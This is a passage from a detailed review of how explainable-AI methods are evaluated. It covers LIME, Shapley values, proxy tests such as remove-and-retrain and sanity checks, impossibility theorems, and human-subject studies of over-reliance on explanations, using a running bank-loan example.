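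This is a strong argument where such a model exists, and the bank should look for one before paying for explanations of a network. It doesn't apply to all of DARPA's programme, which included interpretable models among its strategies and cited Bayesian Rule Lists, which Rudin had helped to develop, as an example. The argument is also weaker for images, sound and text, where a single pixel or letter means little. Rudin pointed to image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with typical parts learned in training, but these still use a deep network to decide which parts look alike.

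The 2021 review by Gunning and colleagues offers a different kind of evidence against the trade-off. They report signs that learning to explain can improve a system's performance by giving it additional guidance. For example, a network trained only on the names of birds might identify a woodpecker by the tree behind it. Training it to mention the red spot on the crown as well encourages it to use features of the bird itself. Gunning and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold in all cases. Their evidence also concerns networks that produce explanations but whose workings people still can't follow directly, so it does not show that a rule list can match a deep network. Some of the improvement may also come from giving the network more labelled information.

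More recent work supports Rudin on tabular data. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven widely used machine learning methods on 20 tabular data sets. An additive model, like Caruana's pneumonia model, adds up a separate curve for each variable. After 68,500 training runs, the researchers concluded that there was no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability on tabular data. They judged interpretability by inspecting the models' graphs and did not test whether users understood them.

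The trade-off is therefore a poor default assumption for a bank that holds tables of income, debts and payments. DARPA's graph used the same curve for this kind of data as for tasks such as translation or writing software, where the trade-off is still a fair description. Nobody has built a model for those tasks that people can follow directly and that comes close to the best neural networks.

### After the programme

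Researchers later put some of the programme's software to other uses. For instance, they used one team's tool for debugging training data to look for deliberately poisoned examples in a data set from TrojAI, a programme run by the American intelligence agencies' research arm. The toolkit was meant for anyone who has to validate an AI system before using it.

The psychology team continued to write about measurement. One member, William Clancey, had worked on MYCIN. His list of the team's work, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, runs to 2023 and includes lessons from tutoring programs and an article on the "minimum necessary rigor" for testing people and AI systems together. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues published the team's questionnaires in a journal article, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023).

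Researchers still use these scales. In February 2026, *Explaining AI Without Code* reported a user study in which every participant completed the eight-item satisfaction scale. In the last item, participants rate whether the explanations let them judge when they should and should not trust the model. This is close to the fifth of Gunning's six questions, but it measures only whether users believe they can make this judgement. To test whether they can, researchers have to show them cases in which the model is wrong.

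## Tests of explanations that use no people

Functionally-grounded tests can catch explanations that misdescribe a model, but their scores are weak evidence of people's understanding until studies with people have validated them. Researchers designed most of these tests for feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its influence on the output. LIME and SHAP are two popular feature-attribution methods.

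### How LIME and Shapley values work

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME to explain single predictions of any classifier. The method divides the input into parts a person can recognise, such as the words of a review or patches of a photograph. It creates thousands of variants with some parts removed and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to variants that resemble the original. The weights in the formula are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for

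*ξ*(*x*) = the *g* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + *Ω*(*g*),

where *f* is the model, *x* the input and *g* a candidate formula. The local loss *L* adds up the squared differences between *f* and *g* over all the variants, each multiplied by its closeness to *x*, which is *π*. The penalty *Ω* grows with the complexity of *g*. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite for any formula with more than a chosen number of words, so the explanation never exceeds that length.

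Suppose the bank's network uses only income and debt to estimate the chance that an applicant will repay. To leave a feature out, the software replaces it with values from other borrowers and averages the results. One applicant, who has a good income and low debts, gets these outputs:

| Features included | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Income | 0.5 |
| Debt | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.8 |

If all four rows count equally, the best linear formula starts at 0.15 and adds 0.4 for income and 0.2 for debt. It gives 0.75 for the full application instead of 0.8, because no linear formula fits all four outputs. Giving more weight to the rows nearest the full application would change the formula, and a limit of one feature would leave only income in the explanation. With more features, LIME can try only a random sample of the variants, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this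 sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. A feature's share is the average change in output when it joins the others, taken over every order in which the features could join. For feature *i*,

*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|!] × [*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)].

Here *F* is the set of all features, |*F*| is their number, and the sum covers every set *S* that does not contain *i*. With two features, the fraction is always ½:

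- Income: ½ (0.5 − 0.2) + ½ (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.4
- Debt: ½ (0.3 − 0.2) + ½ (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.2

The contributions add up to 0.6, the difference between the output with neither feature and the output with both. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, called this property local accuracy. They showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that have it along with two other properties. A feature missing from the input must get zero, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature's effect stays the same or grows in every combination of the other features. They named their version SHAP. They also found a weighting that makes LIME's calculation produce Shapley values.

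Even with these guarantees, the explanations lose information. A second network with outputs of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 also gives contributions of 0.4 and 0.2, although income and debt act independently in it and reinforce each other in the first. Leaving out debt would lower the first network's output to 0.5 and the second's only to 0.6, but the explanations don't show this difference. Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, since 20 features have more than a million subsets. Software therefore uses approximations, many of which assume that features are independent. This can mean running the network on implausible applicants, such as a student with a very large mortgage.

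### Deleting the features marked important

The deletion test checks whether removing the features that an explanation ranks highest changes a network's output more than removing those it ranks low, as it should if the explanation is accurate. The test is easy to run on any model, but an input with missing parts may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change for that reason alone.

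Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network loses because damaged pictures are unfamiliar to it. Their network correctly classified 76.68 per cent of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. When they blanked out 90 per cent of the pixels at random, accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. But a new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the useful information had therefore survived, and the original network had failed mainly because the pictures were unfamiliar.

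Hooker and colleagues' remedy, remove-and-retrain, deletes the pixels a method ranks highest in both the training and the test images, then trains new networks on the altered training images. The further accuracy falls, the better the ranking. They compared each method with a random ranking and with an edge filter, neither of which uses the network. Three common methods did no better than the random ranking. One was the plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. The others were guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals while computing the gradient, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from a blank image to the real one. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for several noisy copies of an image, did worse than a single map. Two variants, one that squares the maps before averaging them and one that takes their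 variance, did far better than random.

After retraining, the researchers are no longer testing the network they set out to explain. Suppose the bank's network relies on debt, and postcode carries the same information. An explanation that names debt is correct, but if the bank deletes debt and retrains, the new network can use postcode and remain just as accurate. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this problem and measured accuracy at several levels of deletion, so that accuracy would fall once every feature in a redundant group was deleted. Even so, the test mainly measures how much information the deleted features hold, and the original network may not have used that information.

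The scores also depend on how smooth or detailed the map is. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that smoothing alone brought one method's score level with those of two methods that produce smoother maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), in a version prepared for a 2026 workshop, describes a persistent "blurriness bias" in this test and a related one. This is probably because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Deleting the pixels marked by a blurry map removes whole patches, while a finely detailed map leaves neighbouring pixels from which the new network can recover what is missing. A method with blurrier maps could therefore score better without describing the original network more accurately.

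### Randomising the network

An explanation of a network should change if the network loses everything it has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps do. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the new map with the original at each step. In a second test, they trained a network to memorise shuffled labels for the training images and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

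Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which marks broad regions using one of the network's last layers, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, because their maps hardly changed even when no learned weights remained. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, because the method multiplies gradients by the image itself. But the signs of the scores, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, soon bore no relation to the original ones.

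Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network. The two looked very similar. A person who sees the outline of a bird in such a map may conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape, even though the map would have shown the same outline for any network.

However, a method can also fail the test because of the choice of images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that when an image shows a handwritten digit on an empty background, the digit is the only thing a map could sensibly highlight. Maps from a trained and an untrained network may therefore agree even if the method works. They built tasks in which the correct region to highlight was known and differed from what would be highlighted for an untrained network. In one, each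 image combined two pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation, which had failed before, now passed, highlighting only the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the untrained one. The evidence is mainly example maps judged by eye, but it is enough to show that the result can depend on the task.

Passing proves even less, since a program that turned a network's weights into meaningless speckles would pass if different weights produced different speckles. Researchers still sometimes conclude too much from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduced an image classifier and found that its maps changed when its weights were randomised. The paper takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

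### Comparing methods with one another

Another approach is to run several explanation methods on the same prediction and see whether they agree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) first interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen them disagree. The data scientists compared which features came top, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the result. They didn't expect the raw numbers to match, because LIME and SHAP calculate different quantities.

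The researchers turned these habits into six measures. Four of them compare the top features, as in this invented example of two explanations for the same loan refusal:

| Rank | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed payments, raises risk | Missed payments, raises risk |
| 2 | Debt, raises risk | Debt, lowers risk |
| 3 | Income, lowers risk | Years in job, lowers risk |
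| 4 | Years in job, lowers risk | Postcode, raises risk |

Three of the four features appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 0.75. Missed payments and debt have the same rank in both, so rank agreement is 0.5. Missed payments and years in job have the same direction in both, so sign agreement is also 0.5. Only missed payments have the same rank and direction, so signed rank agreement is 0.25. The other two measures compare the order of whichever features the user chooses.

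Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on models that process tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same large patches. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

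Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in the input, while Integrated Gradients describes the difference from a reference input, and both can be right about the same network. The pattern of agreement on the tabular data supports this explanation. Gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, and Integrated Gradients agreed with a method that also multiplies gradients by the input. Because methods that work in similar ways give similar answers, their agreement is weak evidence that either is faithful. A loan officer who sees two conflicting lists still has to choose between them, and practitioners had no good way to do so. In 86 per cent of responses to a follow-up study, participants described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what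 to do.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree about them. This might make a network's behaviour simpler around each input and so easier to describe. But once agreement is a training target, it is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are faithful.

### Planting a known answer

None of these tests has a correct explanation to compare with. Researchers can get one by building a model that they already know how to explain. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten words for any review, and checked how many of those words each method found. LIME consistently found more than 90 per cent. However, the classifiers were decision trees and sparse linear models, and LIME, which fits linear formulas, should do well on models that are already nearly linear.

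A planted answer can also expose a bad test, one that scores a wrong explanation above a correct one. In *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) used LIME to explain a decision tree that identified which of 12 medieval copyists had written a passage of the Avila Bible. LIME correctly ranked the features in the tree's rules at the top when it was given the original handwriting measurements. When the researchers replaced three randomly chosen measurements with an absurd value, LIME's explanation became wrong, but its own score for how well its formula fitted the tree rose from 0.13 to 0.39, where 1 is a perfect fit.

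Language models can now write explanations themselves, and researchers can check these against planted answers too. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) introduced more than 2,000 functions with known rules. One function might return the capital of any country outside Asia and "undefined" for countries in Asia. Language-model agents chose inputs, observed the outputs and described each function's rule. The best agent failed to describe 48 per cent of the functions adequately. The agents tended to describe the general rule and miss the exceptions, which would be a serious fault in an audit of a lender, where discrimination may appear only in the exceptions. Language models have improved greatly since 2023, so the failure rate is out of date, but researchers can repeat the test with any new model. The test's main limitation is that real networks may not follow rules as tidy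 as the ones researchers write.

### Testing sparse autoencoders

Much recent work tries to explain what happens inside a language model. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activity in one layer of the model as a combination of a few items from a long list, and rebuilds the original activity from them. Researchers treat each item as a candidate concept and label it by looking at the text that activates it most, such as passages from contracts. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed recent papers and found that concept-based explanations, which include sparse autoencoders, were the most common topic. They also cite evidence that explanation methods in general are unreliable. Their complaint about settings with no clear meaning also applies to sparse autoencoders, where the length of the list is one such setting.

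Researchers can test the labelled items of an autoencoder much as they test saliency maps. They can switch off the item labelled "contracts" and check whether the language model gets worse at predicting the text of contracts but not of recipes. As with deleted pixels, this may put the model into a state that never occurred in training, and its predictions may get worse for that reason. Researchers can also train an autoencoder on a language model with random weights. If its items receive equally sensible labels, sensible labels are no evidence of what the original model had learned. A small model built around known concepts would give researchers a correct answer to check the labels against.

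Another test, specific to this method, puts the rebuilt activity back into the language model and measures how much its predictions deteriorate. A small deterioration shows that the items together preserve most of the information the model uses. It doesn't show that the labels are right, because they aren't used in the rebuilding. An item that responds strongly to contracts might also respond weakly to all other formal prose, and a label based on the strongest examples would leave this out.

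### Twelve properties of an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim left open which qualities a functionally-grounded test should measure. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, filled in much of this level after reviewing several hundred papers. They rejected the idea that a system either is or isn't interpretable, and listed twelve properties that an explanation can have to different degrees:

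| Property | What it means for the explanation of a loan refusal |
|---|---|
| Correctness | It is true of the network |
| Completeness | It covers much of what the network does |
| Consistency | The same application always gets the same explanation |
| Continuity | Nearly identical applications get similar explanations |
| Contrastivity | It shows why the bank refused the loan rather than approving it |
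| Covariate complexity | It uses factors that people can understand |
| Compactness | It is short |
| Composition | Its format and organisation make it clear |
| Confidence | It includes a measure of certainty |
| Context | It suits the needs and expertise of its reader |
| Coherence | It fits what the reader already knows and believes |
| Controllability | The reader can interact with it |

Nauta and colleagues also collected automated tests and sorted them by property, so a researcher can decide what to measure and then find a test for it. *EXCODER* (2026), a paper on explanations for time-series data, uses the scheme this way, measuring completeness by deletion, continuity by small changes to the input, and coherence by agreement between methods. The last choice is doubtful, because two methods can produce the same explanation even when an expert would find it absurd.

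The most useful distinction in the list is between correctness and coherence. In the pneumonia case, an explanation showing that the model treated asthma as lowering the risk would have been correct but incoherent, and its conflict with medical knowledge revealed the problem. Scoring explanations by their agreement with doctors would have given a low score to the one that exposed the error. Nauta and colleagues therefore want the two properties measured separately. They also note that completeness has to be balanced against compactness, since a full account of a large network would overwhelm its reader.

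### Two impossibility results

Some combinations of properties are impossible. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Complete, in a narrower sense than in Nauta's list, means that the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline, such as the training data. Linear means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the contribution it would get from its own function alone.

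Suppose a network scores applicants on income alone. Its average score over the bank's records is 0.3, and an applicant who earns $40,000 scores 0.5. Completeness then requires income's contribution to be 0.2, the difference between the two scores. But the score could be rising or falling with income around $40,000, because the scores of people with very different incomes can bring the average to 0.3 in either case. The applicant therefore can't tell from the contribution whether earning slightly more would raise the score. Linearity extends the argument to networks with other inputs.

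Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this works for any two patterns of behaviour near the input, under two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary around its present value, with some of the baseline lying outside the range of interest. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine the chosen behaviour inside that range with simple bent-line functions outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not. Under these assumptions, any rule for reading the contributions satisfies

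specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

In the example, specificity is how reliably the rule identifies a rising score, and sensitivity is how reliably it identifies a falling one, both in the worst case. A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule beats guessing.

The theorem concerns the worst case over all possible networks, and networks trained in practice might be easier to interpret. The researchers tested this on five tabular and three image data sets. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing, both at telling whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images.

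The result does not rule out a more direct approach, changing the feature and running the model again. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and a user wants to know whether a change of up to 5 per cent in one feature can move the output by 1 per cent. By the researchers' formula, five random trials would detect such an effect about 92 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6⁵) and never raise a false alarm. Ten features that change together would require about 20,000 trials. The user also has to know which question to ask, but people often use attributions to look for problems they had not thought of.

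*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. No ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are closely correlated. Complete here means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order. If debt and postcode carry nearly the same information, two equally accurate networks may rely on different ones. A faithful ranking then has to change from one network to the other, so a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of them. The bank can avoid the contradiction by ranking the two features as tied. If it retrains its network every month, a change in the order of debt and postcode may therefore not be an error in the explanation method.

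### What a proxy can establish

These tests are better at refuting explanations than at confirming them. A method's explanations are unfaithful in a given case if they miss the words that a classifier was built to use, or if they show the same map whatever a network has learned on a task where the maps should differ. A method that passes a test has avoided only one kind of error. Passing several tests with different weaknesses is better evidence, but the tests still check only how the explanation relates to the model.

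Moshkovitz and colleagues observe that a correct explanation can still be too coarse to be useful. It can also be too detailed. A list of 3,000 exact Shapley values might do well on every test of correctness, but no loan officer could absorb it. A method can even score worse than another on a proxy test and help people more. SmoothGrad did worse than a plain gradient in the remove-and-retrain test, but in the experiments by Colin and colleagues it helped people more than plain saliency on the husky task and equally on the leaves. The networks and images differed, so the comparison is loose. Researchers have to test loan officers to learn whether they can predict, from contributions of 0.4 and 0.2, what the network will do if the applicant's debts rise.

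## Experiments on whether explanations help people

Some experiments on explanations measure how well people predict a system. Others measure how good people's own decisions are when the system advises them.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed that the difficulty of an explanation depends on its cognitive chunks, or basic units. They tested this with Lage, Chen and other colleagues in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019). The researchers invented two systems, one that recommended meals to aliens and one that recommended medicines, so that participants would have no relevant knowledge to use. Each explanation was a short set of rules linking conditions, such as rainy weather or a grumpy mood, to types of food or drug.

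They recruited 900 people online and kept 367, mainly by dropping those who failed the practice questions. Participants worked out what the system would recommend, checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or said whether changing one condition would make a difference. The researchers varied the rules and measured how much longer people took to reach a correct answer:

| Change to the explanation | Extra seconds, meals | Extra seconds, medicines |
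|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more item in each conclusion | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 0.9 | 1.9 |

After correction for multiple tests, new concepts had a significant effect with both systems, length with only one, and repetition with neither. A designer who has to choose should therefore worry more about new concepts than repeated terms.

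Lage and colleagues had expected naming a concept to save time. In the loan example, a rule list could define "strained" once, as two missed payments or debts above half a year's income, and use the word in later rules, or it could repeat the full condition each time. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the full condition was repeated. One likely reason is that a definition adds a line to read and makes the reader look in two places. The finding may not apply to concepts the reader already knows.

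None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy. The instructions prioritized accuracy over speed, so participants probably responded to difficulty by taking longer rather than making more mistakes. The practice questions had also screened out the people most likely to make mistakes.

### Predicting a model from partial explanations

Lage's participants could see every rule, but people who receive an explanation of a neural network usually see only part of what it does. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five kinds of explanation on networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and people as earning more or less than $50,000. Their participants, 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, gave 2,166 answers.

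In the forward simulation test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. The explained examples never appeared in the test, so the explanations couldn't reveal the answers. The researchers chose cases so that the model was wrong half the time, so participants couldn't succeed by giving the true answer instead of the model's. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the model's output for an edited version of the input.

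Across both tests, LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on the income data but by 1 point on film reviews. Explanations that showed a similar training example raised accuracy by almost 10 points in the counterfactual test but did not help in forward simulation. No other method had a clear effect. A combination of four methods had no clear effect either, although participants rated it among the best. In general, participants' ratings did not predict whether they would answer correctly.

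In one case where LIME's explanation failed to help, the network rated a review positive, and participants had to predict the new rating after "bittersweet" became "teary" and two other words changed. The rating switched to negative. LIME had listed five words with tiny weights beside a constant of 0.91, so nothing in its explanation suggested that these changes would matter.

The experiment was small, and most estimates had a margin of error of about 8 to 13 points, so it could have missed useful effects. Hase and Bansal also made 20 comparisons. Only two were significant, and about one would look significant by chance. Their positive results need repeating before anyone relies on them.

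### Transparent models and missed mistakes

If partial explanations are the problem, people should do better with a model simple enough to show in full. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its output. The four versions made the same predictions for almost every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

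The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. But they followed it no more closely than others followed the eight-feature black box, although they would have made better estimates by copying the model. People who saw the weights of the eight-feature model were worst at predicting its output and made the largest errors in their own estimates.

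The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, gave the same result.

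In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model. The researchers measured how far each person then moved towards the model's price:

weight of advice = |*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|,

where *u*₁ is the first estimate, *u*₂ the final one and *m* the model's price. Someone who moves from $600,000 to $800,000 after seeing a model price of $1,000,000 has a weight of 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. This time, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the mistake.

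Information overload may explain why people who saw the weights were worse at correcting the model's mistake, since people busy with the weights may not notice an odd apartment. Another possible explanation is anchoring. In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's price just before giving their own, and those who could see the weights guessed its inflated price more accurately. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed that step, and seeing the weights still made people worse at correcting the mistake, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation. The difference disappeared when a message warned participants about the unusual mix of rooms, as the overload account predicts.

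Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the three-bathroom apartment by using the model's weights to work out where it would fail. Transparency thus helped researchers who could study the model in advance, but it did not help people who had to price one apartment after another. The researchers did not conclude that models should be opaque. Their experiments tested only one type of model, and the participants were laypeople, who may have distrusted a two-feature model because they could see six other facts that it ignored.

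### Deciding better than the person or the system alone

Several earlier experiments had reported that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in those experiments the AI alone was more accurate than the person and the AI together. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for instance, people were right 51 per cent of the time on their own and 75 per cent with the AI's advice, while the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. An explanation could therefore raise the combined score just by persuading people to accept the AI's answer more often.

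Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 participants to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions. Some participants worked alone, and others saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence. The rest also saw an explanation of its first choice, of its first two choices, or of its first choice with the second added only when its confidence was low. On the reviews, participants earned an extra bonus for getting more than 90 per cent right, which they could not do by copying the AI.

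On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82 per cent, people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89, and those who also saw LIME's highlights of the words behind the AI's first choice scored 88. In all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but no type of explanation, including those written by a human expert, improved scores significantly over showing the recommendation and confidence alone.

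The averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's first choice tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, but lowered it on the beer reviews and the logic questions when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, accuracy rose by 5 points when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people found its mistakes there easy to spot.

Cau and Spano also found confidence important when they compared local and global explanations for approving loans and screening job candidates. The AI's confidence was the strongest predictor of accuracy and over-reliance in their analysis. A bank could therefore try displaying the network's confidence before paying for explanations, if the network is right more often when it is more confident.

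### Over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a system's advice when it is wrong. It can increase even while decisions improve. Suppose the bank's network is right about 80 of 100 applications, the only choices are to approve or refuse, and any explanation at all makes loan officers follow the network more often. A new officer can't tell good advice from bad, while an experienced officer already rejects many of the network's mistakes. The numbers are invented:

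| Officer and condition | Right advice followed, out of 80 | Wrong advice followed, out of 20 | Correct decisions, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, no explanation | 56 | 14 | 62 |
| New, any explanation | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| Experienced, no explanation | 76 | 8 | 88 |
| Experienced, any explanation | 78 | 10 | 88 |
| Experienced, explanation that exposes mistakes | 76 | 4 | 92 |
| Anyone who always follows the network | 80 | 20 | 80 |

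The new officer makes 12 more correct decisions because most of the extra advice she follows is right, but she understands the network no better and catches only two of its mistakes, down from six. The experienced officer's score stays the same because he accepts two more good recommendations and two more bad ones, much as in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. Only the explanation that exposes the network's mistakes leads to appropriate trust.

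In general, if the network is right in a share *a* of cases, and an officer follows right advice at rate *r* and wrong advice at rate *w*, the share of correct decisions is

*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*).

An explanation that raises both rates by the same amount *d* changes this share by (2*a* − 1) × *d*. For the new officer, *a* is 0.8 and *d* is 0.2, which gives the gain of 0.12. But if a recession reduced the network's accuracy to 40 per cent, the same explanation would lead her to make four fewer correct decisions in every 100. Overall accuracy alone can't show whether an officer has learned when to trust the network or just follows its advice more often, right or wrong. Researchers therefore need to report the results for right and wrong advice separately.

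### Whether simplified tasks predict real decisions

Forward simulation is easier to run than a test of people's decisions, and asking people which explanation they prefer is easier still. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested the same two styles of explanation on a simplified task and a real decision. Participants saw pictures of meals, along with advice about whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The advice came from a simulated AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. The AI explained its advice with either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

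In the simplified task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves, of whom 65 saw explanations. Each person who saw explanations saw both styles:

| Measure | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people making decisions | 37% | 63% |
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
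| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People making decisions preferred the explanation style that left them worse at catching mistakes, the reverse of the preference in the prediction task. The prediction scores did not reveal this difference. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

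They attribute this to mental effort. Someone who has to predict the AI must study its explanation, while someone making a decision can glance at it and accept the advice. Interviews in which 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud supported this account. Eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task, probably because having to talk made them pay attention.

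The result weakens the link between human-grounded and application-grounded evaluation, but it tests only part of that link, because the task changed while the participants in both experiments were lay people recruited online. People who saw explanations made 74 per cent of decisions correctly, compared with 68 per cent for people who saw only the advice. The advice-only group had just 19 members.

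Some tests involve people without measuring whether an explanation helps them. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, Mohseni and Ragan (2018) asked ten people to outline the most important part of each of 100 pictures, then compared the outlines with LIME's highlights. People had outlined 39 per cent of the area LIME highlighted, and LIME highlighted 58 per cent of the area people had outlined. This comparison measures whether an explanation resembles human reasoning, not whether it is correct.

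### Professionals doing their own work

*Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals* tested whether experts are better at resisting bad advice by asking eye-care professionals to decide how urgently patients needed a specialist.

 *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024), to give the paper its fuller title, reports what happened when they had advice from an AI that was right in 80 per cent of cases:

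| What the professionals saw | Correct referrals | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 58% | 72% |
| Advice and the importance of each variable | 60% | 78% |
| Advice and a scoring system | 62% | 79% |

All three groups did better than professionals without AI, but the differences in accuracy between the three could be due to chance. Even the best group was far less accurate than the AI alone, so these professionals lost more accuracy by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. If each referral was a choice between two answers, then by the formula above, raising agreement by 7 points without better judgement would add about 4 points of accuracy (0.6 × 0.07), which is the whole difference between the first group and the last. The explanations may therefore have led the professionals to follow the AI more often without helping them judge when it was right.

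### Explanations written by language models

A language model can generate fluent prose to support a recommendation, which may be easier to follow than a list of weights but may also be more persuasive when the recommendation is wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports experiments that varied how persuasive such explanations were. The explanations produced no meaningful gain in average accuracy or in how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. People relied on the AI more, and their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones. Persuasive explanations also slowed people's decisions.

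In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered once after seeing the AI's prediction and again after seeing an explanation, in some cases written by a language model. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 34 per cent both times. When it was right, accuracy fell from 65 to 62 per cent. The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction, but it found no evidence that explanations help most when the AI is wrong, which is when people need them.

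Another approach is to present evidence for and against each answer instead of defending one. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared this "evaluative" support with conventional explanations for people reporting illegal online content. With evaluative support, people's accuracy fell less when the AI was wrong. However, they took longer over each decision (a median of 236 seconds against 204), and the support did not reliably improve the reasons they gave in their reports.

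### Pooling the experiments

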